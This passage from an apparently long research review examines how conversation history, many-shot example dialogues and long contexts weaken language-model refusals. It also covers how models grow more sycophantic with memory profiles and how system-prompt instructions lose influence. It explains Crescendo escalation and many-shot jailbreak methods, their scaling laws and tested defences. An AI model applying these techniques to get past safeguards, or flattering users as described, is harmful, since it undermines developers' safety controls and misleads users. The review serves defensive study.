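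They then took five successful Crescendo conversations, kept the final harmful reply the same, and varied k, the number of recent turns the model read. With k = 1, it read only the last request and the reply. As k increased, the classifier tended to label fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. The largest drop usually came between k = 1 and k = 2. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a blunt statement of the attacker's goal, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose considerably.

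This suggests why gradual escalation may never trigger a refusal. Each request seems harmless given the conversation so far, so the model may never enter the internal state that normally leads to one. That would also explain why the extra training helped so little against automated Crescendo attacks, which still succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% on the original model. In earlier tests, the same training had cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to an average of 3.8%.

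Bullwinkel and colleagues also put the entire conversation into a single user message. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the model generally still produced the harmful content, so dividing these conversations into turns was not what made the attack work. The researchers also stopped the model from using its own earlier replies when it processed the final one. In some conversations this made the final reply register as more harmful, which means the earlier replies had been helping the attack. In others it made little difference, probably because the attack relied mostly on the user's messages.

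Five conversations with one small, older model and its hardened variant are not much evidence. The classifier may also be responding to some other difference between long conversations and the single exchanges it was trained on. Each additional turn also added both length and content, so the test with k can't separate their effects. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) avoids this problem for models' own replies by replacing each earlier reply with a neutral phrase, repeated to match the original reply's word count.

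Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, kept the final harmful request fixed and shuffled the exchanges before it. Compliance fell substantially. The model had read the same material in the same number of turns, so neither turn position nor token count can explain the drop.

Cutting the history short also lowered compliance, but cutting it to the last two exchanges lowered compliance more than cutting it to the last one. If compliance simply rose with the number of turns, keeping two exchanges should have lowered it less. Inserting a refusal lowered compliance wherever it went, most of all when it came late or replaced the opening exchange. This may help explain why editing out refusals worked so well for Crescendo's developers.

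Li and colleagues conclude that the failures fundamentally depend on accumulated history, but their figures suggest it plays a smaller role. When they removed the history from attacks on Llama 3 8B, the failure rate dropped by 25.5%. They report a 94% failure rate for the full attack on the same model and benchmark, so the model would still have failed on about 70% of the requests without the history.

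Li and colleagues also tracked the model's refusal direction, a pattern in its representations that is strong when it is about to refuse. A direct harmful request scored 2.35 on this measure. The score was 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. About 94% of the drop came in the first turn, although they describe a steady drift away from refusal. They acknowledge elsewhere that a model can fail without gradual erosion. The attack also rewords the request at the outset, so the drop reflects the new wording as well as the conversation history. All the models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now have successors.

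### Long histories with no attacker

An attacker writes each message to get a particular reply. Jain and colleagues tested whether ordinary histories, which have no such aim, also make models more agreeable. They took two weeks of conversations from each of 38 student participants and placed each student's history before ten new requests for personal advice. The requests were based on posts to a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human readers 81.5% of the time.

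The researchers compared replies with no history to replies with the user's own conversation in the context. They also tested a memory profile, which summarised the user based on that conversation and came with an instruction to personalise the reply. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with the user's conversation | Change with a memory profile |
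|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

For three of the five models, the memory profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it summarised. Length can't explain this, because the profile is shorter. Facts about the user may have more effect when they are concentrated, or the instruction to personalise may be responsible. Chat services that remember users across conversations could therefore produce some of the effects of a long history from the first message.

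Jain and colleagues also tried unrelated conversations of the same length, written by ChatGPT, which revealed nothing about the user. These raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. For GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini, the effect was close to that of the user's own conversation. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a long harmless history, whatever its content, can make a model more agreeable, although the style of the ChatGPT conversations might also play a part. The figures for Llama 4 Scout are less reliable because it produced gibberish with some histories, and the researchers had to exclude 55% of the unrelated conversations and 38% of the real ones.

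The study can't show whether sycophancy keeps growing as a conversation gets longer. Participants sent between 14 and 277 queries, but the statistical analysis compares having a history with having none and includes no term for its length. Because the analysis also lets the effect vary with gender and politics, the published changes strictly apply only to participants who were neither men nor liberals, though the differences between groups were not significant. Nobody disputed the model's advice, so the study doesn't test whether the model gives way under pressure.

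A separate test with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini gives clearer evidence that content matters. Participants rated, on a four-point scale, how well the models' explanations of political issues matched their own views. Adding their conversation history made no significant difference on average, but the match improved when the model could correctly infer their politics from it. The rating rose by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini with each step on a five-point scale of how well the model understood them.

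In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a long task. In some tasks, another model debated the tested model or tried to persuade it, and the questions were about moral dilemmas and safety. In others, the tested model read political texts or did research online, and the questions were about politics.

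After a debate, GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 on 24.9%. When the other model used relevant information to persuade them, they changed on 72.7% and 27.2%. Reading changed fewer answers, from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok 4. Research changed between 1.7% of answers, for GPT-5, and 10.8%. GPT-5's low rate suggests that its political answers rarely change by chance. Many of the changes may be reasonable responses to good arguments.

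Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the tasks from two to ten rounds of persuasion. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated positions mostly in the early rounds, but their choices of what to do, tested separately, kept shifting as the conversation went on. Testing only stated positions would miss this later change.

The reading passages were 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens long. Longer passages from conservative texts generally produced larger shifts. Passages from progressive texts either changed the models' positions early or hardly changed them at all. The models mostly began with progressive answers, so they had less room to move in that direction. The same number of tokens can therefore have quite different effects, depending on what the text argues and the model's initial position.

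To find out which parts of a text changed the models' positions, Geng and colleagues blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences most relevant to each question. This had no consistent effect on how often the models shifted, and the researchers conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than specific information. That conclusion seems too strong, because the texts could be up to 80,000 words long, so most of the material remained. Grok 4 also shifted on 90% of the questions in this test when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences from the conservative texts, as often as when it read the full texts. Testing an equally long text on an unrelated subject would show more directly how much of the shift comes from length.

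### Which content matters, and a missing test

A model's earlier compliance seems to raise its later compliance the most. Jordan cites a 2026 experiment by Meincke and colleagues that added a scripted act of compliance to the conversation before an objectionable request. GPT-5 mini then failed to refuse 65.8% of the time, up from 32.7%. In Jordan's own experiment, putting an extreme request before the smaller one raised the same model's compliance by only 5.2 points, which could be due to chance. The two experiments used different requests, so the contrast is only suggestive. Compliance also rises when a gradual approach makes a harmful request look ordinary, and details about the user make models agree more.

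Earlier refusals usually lower compliance with harmful requests and requests for usable content. The clearest exception is the larger Claude models, which are more willing to give a hedged opinion after declining something more extreme. A single harmless exchange either makes little difference or, for Jordan's opinion questions, lowers compliance. The effect of many harmless exchanges is much less certain, because none of these studies applies the same pressure at several points in a long harmless conversation.

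Besides running escalating conversations, Basta and colleagues gave a random quarter of the questions a single push of each strength, each in a fresh conversation. Their design allows a comparison between a strong push on its own and one that follows two weaker pushes. But the answers that were easiest to change had already dropped out of the escalating conversations before the strongest push. The earlier turns also contained pressure, so the comparison can't show the effect of earlier turns without it.

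*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) comes closer in that it repeats the same 20 questions as the context grows from 2,000 tokens, and some of those questions state a false figure and ask the model to confirm it. But the added text is all documents, so the design tests the effect of token length, not the number of turns.

The missing experiment would present the same objection, or the same request that the model ought to refuse, after 0, 10, 40 and 160 harmless exchanges, with each question randomly assigned to a depth. The earlier exchanges would share the question's subject in some conversations but not in others, because Jordan's experiment did not settle whether that matters. One control would put the history in a single block, and another would apply no pressure. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in capitulation from 5% to 10% would require about 435 independent conversations at each depth.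 That number is manageable, since Jordan ran 600 for each combination of model and opening, although conversations of 160 exchanges would cost far more to run.

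## What does a long run of example dialogues in one prompt do?

Inventing the earlier turns is one way to separate the effect of their content from the effect of their number. In a many-shot prompt, the attacker writes a long series of dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, adds the real request at the end and sends everything as one message. The model hasn't conceded anything, the user hasn't pressed it, and it has only one chance to fail. If it complies, the cause must be the length of the text or its content, and researchers disagree about which.

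### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that pairs English words with their French translations, after which the model translates the next English word. The examples don't change the model's weights (the numbers set during training), and their effect ends once they are no longer in the context.

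Many-shot prompts use the same ability to set a pattern in which the assistant answers everything. This can work because a chat model has no record of its past replies apart from the transcript, where special markers show who wrote each passage. In training, the passages marked as the assistant's are usually the model's own, so invented replies can pass for its past behaviour. Some researchers enter the dialogues as separate earlier turns instead of one block, but the exchanges are invented either way. In a real conversation, the model might have refused some requests, and those refusals would have stayed in the context.

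### The power law

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues measured the effect on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all long superseded. The attack on Claude 2.0 never worked with five examples. With 256 it worked consistently, and the rate of harmful replies was still rising in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answers.

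They also found a simple formula for the trend:

−log P(n) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and P(n) is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply after reading them. The left side is zero when that reply is certain and grows as it becomes less likely. C sets how unlikely the reply is at the start, α sets how quickly the examples make it more likely, and K is the part that remains no matter how many examples there are. When K is zero, the formula is a power law, which forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, with C setting its height and α its slope.

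The table shows three illustrative cases with K = 0. The values are invented, not measurements of any model.

| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

Doubling C quadruples the number of examples needed to reach a given probability, so reaching 37% takes 256 examples instead of 64. Halving α instead raises that number to 4,096. With the original values of C and α, around the seventh example adds the most, about one percentage point, and the 256th adds less than a tenth of a point.

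Anil and colleagues measured how likely the model was to produce specific harmful texts, averaged over many requests. These probabilities are not success rates, because an attacker would be satisfied with any wording of a harmful answer. But they show changes long before the attack starts to succeed.

### What training changed

Ordinary safety training mainly raised C, which made the harmful reply less likely at the start. It did not reduce α, so additional examples kept making the reply more likely. Anil and colleagues then trained models specifically to respond harmlessly to many-shot prompts of up to ten examples, and again α hardly changed. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), says such training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

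A long enough delay could still work in practice, because the context window is limited. If training raised C from 8 to 80 in the first case above, reaching 37% would take 6,400 examples instead of 64. At 270 tokens each, those examples would take up about 1.7 million tokens, which is too many for a one-million-token window. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher C might be enough for models with limited windows, but they object that an attacker can lower C again by combining many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks.

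"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also reports that in-context learning on harmless tasks follows power laws, and that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have a larger exponent α, meaning they learned faster from added examples. If the same mechanism underlies this learning and the attack, blocking the attack could damage models' useful ability to learn from examples in the prompt, and more capable models could be more vulnerable.

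In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) propose a different formula, in which the model acts as if it were estimating what kind of text it is reading. Suppose the odds that the transcript shows a compliant assistant start at 1 to 1,000, and each example doubles them. After ten examples the odds are about even. If training had made the starting odds a hundred times lower, only about seven more examples would be needed to reach even odds. Under this formula, lowering the starting odds therefore protects much less than raising C does under the power law.

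The data don't clearly favour either formula. Across seven models of the Llama and Gemma families, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and 0.168 for the power law, and most differences between the formulas could be due to chance. *Bayesian scaling laws* does support the earlier finding about training. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning and found that tuning lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but did not stop the model from picking it up from examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that in-context learning in the same model follows an S-shaped curve, so the first and last examples may have little effect.

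### Can training flatten the slope?

Ackerman and Panickssery found that it can, at least in one small model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including ordinary chats and many-shot prompts followed by an appropriate reply. Half of the attack prompts used the model's standard speaker markers, and the rest used made-up labels.

They tested the model with up to 48 examples from four sets, one designed to make it insult the user and three to make it answer harmful questions. A negative slope means that the bad reply becomes more likely as examples accumulate. Training changed the slope for insults from −0.013 to 0.001, and afterward the slope was also flat or slightly positive for two of the harmful-question sets. With 48 examples, training raised the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged acceptable from 4% to 100% on insults and from 56% to 98% on one of the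 harmful-question sets.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from Anil and colleagues' result to the made-up labels. Without them, the training did not carry over to new kinds of attack. The training seems to have done little damage. The model learned a harmless task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared replies in ordinary conversations, it picked the original model's 53% of the time and the retrained model's 22%.

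On the remaining harmful set, the slope was still −0.011 after training. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They consider this out of reach because, they say, the model's context window is 8,192 tokens. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran Llama 3.1 models with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could send a 32,000-token prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment shows that training can change α, but on this set it may only have increased the number of examples the attack needs.

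### Defences that change the prompt

Another defence is to add text to the prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tested this on a 205-example prompt that succeeded 61% of the time on requests involving deception. Adding warnings before and after the prompt cut its success rate to 2%, while adding examples of refusals before it cut the rate only to 54%. They did not test whether the warnings made the model less useful for ordinary requests.

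The refusals may have had little effect because they came first. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one example of a refused harmful request to attack prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. The attacks succeeded 63.5% of the time without the example, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end, after the attacker's request. Adding it barely changed scores on ordinary benchmarks or how often the model refused harmless requests.

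Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, found that position matters for harmful examples too. They gave models 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in different orders. Putting the harmful ones last produced more compliance than putting them first, by about 35 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B, 19 for Llama 3.1 8B and 13 for OLMo 3.1 32B. The formulas above can't capture this effect because they include the number of examples but not their order.

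### Is it the examples or the length?

Adding examples also makes the prompt longer, and Kim and colleagues argue that the length is the main factor. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with different material and then made one of 50 harmful requests. When they spread 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples across the full length, the attack's success depended more on the number of tokens than on the number of examples. Meaningless filler text also worked. Harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models.

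But in these comparisons the prompt also began with an instruction that gave the model a malicious role. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, although attacks tended to succeed more often near the maximum length. The experiments therefore show mainly how length affects a jailbreak that is already in the prompt. Attack success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum.

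The harmful examples may also have been unusually weak. Kim and colleagues took them from public datasets, which developers may have used in safety training, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. Before instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to the harmful examples than to the harmless ones. After tuning, it was more vulnerable to the harmless ones, perhaps because tuning had taught it to recognise that kind of attack.

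Dai and Patel's experiment separates content from length more cleanly. They entered between 4 and 128 examples as earlier turns, capped the length of each, and varied the share that were harmful. They made 1,404 harmful requests, each with two random selections of examples. For a given number of examples, compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B. Length can't explain this, because the contexts had the same number of turns and similar amounts of text.

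Dai and Patel also kept the number of harmful examples fixed and added harmless ones before them, which made the conversation longer. Compliance fell in Llama and Gemma and didn't change significantly in OLMo. It rose very slightly in GPT-OSS-20B, where no mixture of examples had much effect. They suggest that the harmless examples reinforced the picture of a helpful and harmless assistant. The effect depends on training. An earlier version of OLMo, which hadn't yet been through the training stage that compares better and worse replies, complied more as harmless examples were added.

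Anil and colleagues had already found that the effect of a long prompt depends on its content. Examples of discrimination alone failed to elicit deceptive content from Claude 2.0, but a varied set with no examples of deception worked as well as examples of deception.

The two sides may disagree partly because they tested different lengths. Dai and Patel cap each example at 2,000 characters, so 128 of them come to roughly 64,000 tokens at most, while Kim and colleagues saw the sharp late rise near 128,000 tokens. Content could matter most at moderate lengths, and a separate weakness could appear when the context window is nearly full. Below that point, the evidence that content matters more is considerably stronger, because it comes from a larger test that had no malicious instruction and held the number of examples constant.

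Part of Dai and Patel's experiment also comes close to the missing test of harmless conversations, because some of the contexts contained only harmless exchanges, up to 128 of them. However, their statistical tests compare different mixtures of the same length, not harmless conversations of different lengths.

### How newer models respond

Chen and colleagues report much lower success rates on commercial models than on small open ones. With 32 examples, the attack succeeded 10.2% of the time on GPT-4o and 10.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256, it succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. All of these models now have successors.

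How the success rate grows with the number of examples is less certain than its overall level, because the paper's figures conflict. In one place, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B is 39.5% with 32 examples. In another, it is 22.0% with 32 examples and reaches 39.5% only with 256.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports attacks using images as well as text on more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. In every model, the success rate rose with the number of harmful examples. It also rose with the share of examples that were harmful. So newer models can still learn harmful behaviour from examples, at least when images are involved.

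Reasoning before answering may help models resist many-shot attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI researchers Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues used many-shot prompts to try to make o1-preview and o1-mini answer maths problems wrongly, for example by always answering 42. The attack generally succeeded less often as the models spent longer reasoning, although they had no special training against it. But each maths problem had one right answer, and the models were explicitly told to ignore the text containing the attack. With harmful requests, it is often unclear what the rules allow. When another kind of attacker reworded such requests, more reasoning did not reliably help, because the attacker often found a version that the model could answer without clearly breaking a rule.

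### From invented dialogues to real late turns

The power law relates compliance to the number of earlier examples of compliance, not to the number of turns. After 40 refusals, the context contains 40 examples of refusing. The hazard at turn 41 covers only conversations in which the model hasn't yet failed, so n is still zero if only outright failures count as examples. Even a large α therefore gives no reason to expect the hazard to rise.

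The law is more relevant after the first failure, when each harmful reply becomes an example for the next. It could help explain why some models keep failing once they have started. But a user who has to get every example from the model will struggle to build a long series. In the first illustrative case, the probability after one example is only 0.03%. A many-shot attacker avoids this problem by writing the examples. Gradual escalation may avoid it too, if slightly improper replies also work as examples, but none of these experiments tests that.

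A model's resistance to invented dialogues is also a poor guide to its resistance in real ones. GPT-OSS-20B barely responded to 128 examples, but its share of safe replies roughly halved in Salmani and Lewis's simulated conversations. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap with the same set of harmful requests. Crescendo succeeded 46.0% of the time on GPT-4o and 57.0% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, four to five times as often as many-shot prompts.

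The effect of example order may carry over better to real conversations. If the latest examples influence the model most, its behavior at turn 40 could depend more on whether it has just refused or complied than on how it behaved in the first ten turns.

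## Does a long context weaken refusals when nobody is pressing?

Surrounding a harmful request with harmless text weakens refusals in some models, strengthens them in others and barely affects many recent ones. The experiments that found this made the request only once and included no examples of compliance. If length alone weakened refusals, pressure would be more likely to work late in any long conversation.

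### A harmful request beside a long document

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, all of which now have successors, on 1,543 instructions that invite an unsafe reply. Each instruction came with web text on a related subject, averaging 5,424 words. The model replied once with the instruction placed before the text and once with it placed after, and passed only if both replies were safe. The table compares the pass rate with the share of safe replies to the instruction alone.

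| Model | Safe with no document | Safe in both positions with a document | Square of the first figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 77% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 40% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72% | 31% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 13% | 55% |

The last column is there because the comparison isn't quite fair, since the model has two chances to fail with a document and only one without. If the document had no effect and the two replies failed independently, the pass rate would be the square of the first figure. Replies to the same instruction tend to agree, so the second chance lowers the pass rate by less than that. It could account for most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but less than a third of the drop for Llama 3.1 8B.

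Because the document adds both length and content, Lu and colleagues ran two smaller experiments to separate the two effects. In the first, they gave 400 instructions to two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models, either with no document or with one of three texts of the same length: random words, a document on another subject, or the original document. All four models were least safe with the original document. For the Llama models, though, the kind of text made little difference, so much of the loss of safety came from having any long text in the context.

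The second experiment rebuilt long documents at different lengths, adding the most relevant paragraphs first. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. The Llama models kept getting less safe as the text grew, even though each added paragraph was less relevant than the last. Length therefore seems to matter for Llama 3.1, while for GPT-4o a short relevant passage seems to cause nearly all of the drop in safety. A related document may make a bad request look like ordinary research or editing, much as the early turns of a gradual escalation do.

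Length has far less effect on how models handle plainly harmful requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) included a control in which 100 such requests appeared word for word inside a long text. All 15 models handled every request safely when there was no other text. On average, they handled 96% safely with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. Much of that drop comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 72% and then 55%. At 64,000 tokens, the other 14 models were all at 91% or above, and six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were still at 100%.

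Newer models can't be the only reason the results differ, because GPT-4o mini was tested in both studies. It went from 64% to 37% in LongSafety, but only from 100% to 97% in Fu and colleagues' control, which used texts several times longer. The requests probably explain most of the gap. Fu and colleagues took theirs from AdvBench, a public set of blatant requests that developers have been able to train against since 2023, and they counted a reply as unsafe only if it fully carried out the request. Many of the LongSafety instructions are borderline, such as a request to rewrite an article so that it defends lying. When a model could plausibly either refuse or comply, the surrounding text can more easily change its response.

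### Where the request sits

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept the context at 20,000 tokens and varied the position of the harmful request. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies most often when the request came first, and steadily less often as it moved towards the end. A browser agent built on GPT-4o was also less safe with the request at the start than at the end. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is due to safety training, because its examples usually show a request followed directly by a refusal. A request followed by 20,000 tokens is quite unlike those examples.

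Qwen2.5 7B refused least often when the request was in the middle of the context, but it also produced the least harm in that position, apparently because it lost track of the task.

These results are reassuring about late pressure. A user who pushes at message 40 puts the request at the very end of the context, where the models in this experiment were safest. The earliest material, such as the developer's instructions or an early refusal, ends up far from the reply. If length does weaken a chatbot's refusals late in a conversation, the more likely reason is that this early material has lost its influence.

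### Refusing less without doing more harm

Qwen's result also shows why a refusal rate is hard to interpret by itself. A model may look safer than it is if it can no longer do the task, and it may stop refusing without becoming more dangerous.

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured both refusals and competence. They gave AI agents harmful tasks that required several simulated tools, along with harmless versions of the same tasks, and padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens. To limit the effect of task difficulty, they used the easiest version of each task, which included step-by-step instructions. The table shows the results when the padding was random tokens placed after the task.

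| Model | Score on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell to zero at 200,000 tokens | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell by about 10 points | Dipped, then jumped near the limit of its context window |
| GPT-5 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond | Very high at every length tested |

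The paper gives two conflicting figures for Grok 4 Fast. The abstract puts its refusal rate at about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the main text reports that the rate halved from 80%. Either would be a large drop, but at that length the agent couldn't complete even a harmless task, so an attacker would have gained little. The model's advertised context window is two million tokens, but its performance had already collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000.

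At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's score for completing harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original value, but by a rough calculation, lost competence contributed more to that drop than extra refusals did. The share of harmful tasks it didn't refuse fell from about 95% to 60%, and its score on harmless tasks halved. Together, these changes would cut the harmful-task score to about 0.32 of its original value (60/95 × 1/2). Even the extra refusals may not reflect caution. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them, and the refusal rate came back down at 800,000 tokens.

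The timing of refusals also matters when an agent can use tools. With more padding, a larger share of Grok 4 Fast's refusals came after it had used at least one tool. A refusal rate counts these refusals the same as immediate ones, although the agent may already have run a search or sent a message.

The type and position of the padding also affected competence. GPT-4.1-nano did best with passages of fiction and worst with a list of other tasks it had to ignore. Both it and Grok 4 Fast did better when the task came after the padding, close to the reply. The study covers only four models, and Hadeliya and colleagues reached three of them through an outside service whose safety filters might have affected the results.

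Incompetence mostly makes models look safer on these tests, because writing a harmful answer takes some skill. A model that produces more harmful answers as the text grows, as Llama 3.1 did in LongSafety, really has become less safe. A steady or improving safety score is weaker evidence, because the model might just be confused. But confusion probably doesn't explain the high scores in the control that Fu and colleagues ran, because the models did well on comparable harmless tasks in long texts.

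Models can do worse at a task when its details are spread over several messages, even if the conversation is short. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) had a simulated user reveal the details of tasks, such as writing code or solving a maths problem, one message at a time. The 15 models they tested scored 90% on average when they received the whole task at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. The drop appeared even in conversations of two turns, so length can't be the main cause.

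Laban and Hayashi repeated each conversation many times. A model's best runs were only a little worse than before, but the gap between its best and worst runs grew much wider. Models often guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early and then relied on it even after the user had supplied the real details. Here too, what a model had already written affected what it wrote next, though the conversations contained no pressure and nothing harmful.

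Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models haven't lost any ability but misinterpret vague messages. When a second program rewrote the user's messages as explicit instructions, the models recovered much of their performance. In a study of late pressure, some wrong answers at turn 20 may therefore come from an early misunderstanding and would have appeared without any pressure.

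### How an early instruction can lose influence

Developers give many chatbots their rules in a system prompt, a block of instructions at the start of the context. The most common explanation for why these rules fade is attention dilution.

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it gathers information from the earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Many small units, called attention heads, do this in parallel. Each head scores every earlier token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the information stored at those tokens. Because the total is fixed, any weight given to new tokens leaves less for older ones.

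Suppose the instruction has P tokens, the whole context has n, and each instruction token gets w times the weight of any other token. The instruction's share of attention is then:

share = (P × w) / (P × w + n − P)

Under uniform attention, w is 1 and the share is P/n. A 500-token instruction gets 10% of the attention in a context of 5,000 tokens and 0.5% in one of 100,000. For the instruction to keep 10% in the longer context, each of its tokens would need about 22 times the weight of each other token. If a head always gave the instruction's tokens that much extra weight, the instruction's share would still fall from 71% in the shorter context to 10% in the longer one.

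This arithmetic applies to text in the context. The tendency to refuse that a model learns in safety training is stored in its weights, which don't change as the conversation grows. Dilution therefore better explains why a chatbot stops following its developer's rules than why it stops refusing to help with weapons.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, both long superseded, kept following their system prompts as a conversation went on. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one telling it always to reply in French. At each round they replaced the latest message with a test question and checked whether the reply still followed the instruction. The chatbots followed their instructions significantly less within eight rounds. Each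 copy also began to follow the other's instruction, though a copy drifted from its own instruction even when the other had none.

In the attention head that Li and colleagues plotted, the instruction's share of attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If every token counted equally, the share would have fallen smoothly, whoever wrote the new text. Their explanation is that a model's own words resemble the text it is already working from, whereas a user's message brings in something new. If so, a series of user messages would reduce attention to an instruction more than one long reply with the same number of tokens. That would be an effect of turns rather than length, but the evidence for it is a single head in a 7-billion-parameter model, over 12 conversations.

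Li and colleagues also tried to undo the loss with a method called split-softmax. If the system prompt's share of attention is π, they replace it with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and reduce the other weights to compensate. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.5% becomes about 7%. The chatbot then followed its instructions better but scored lower on a general knowledge exam. For the same drop in exam score, split-softmax helped more than repeating the system prompt in early rounds, but less in later ones.

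### Attention is not the same as influence

An instruction can influence a reply even when the model pays little attention to it at that moment. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, distinguishes two routes by which a prompt influences a reply. The model can attend to the prompt directly, or it can attend to later tokens that already carry information from the prompt, which Xiang calls relay. Attention to the prompt can also convey nothing specific to it, because trained models often put a lot of weight on the first token whatever it is. In Xiang's measurements, attention weights predicted how quickly a model forgot its prompt only during a short period early in training.

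Xiang measured influence more directly, by running a model on two different prompts followed by the same text and comparing its internal states. Any difference must come from the prompts. After t tokens of shared text, the difference had shrunk roughly in proportion to t^(−α). Uniform dilution alone would give α = 1, so ten times as much text would leave a tenth of the difference. Beyond the first layers of trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7, which leaves between a fifth and just over a quarter of the difference after the same tenfold increase.

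Xiang also proved that, under certain conditions on the model, the difference eventually shrinks at least as fast as a constant times P(log t)^(L−1)/t, where P is the prompt's length and L is the number of layers. For real trained models, the constant is too large for this bound to be informative at the text lengths Xiang measured, which were at most 2,048 tokens.

To test whether dilution causes the forgetting, Xiang increased attention to the prompt by the amount that would cancel dilution if attention were uniform. In the last layer of a small model, this lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25, while the same boost to a different stretch of text lowered it only to 0.53. So dilution seems responsible in these models, although the boost also made the model worse at predicting text. The models had between 160 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and most had no chat training, so the rates may not carry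 over to a commercial chatbot.

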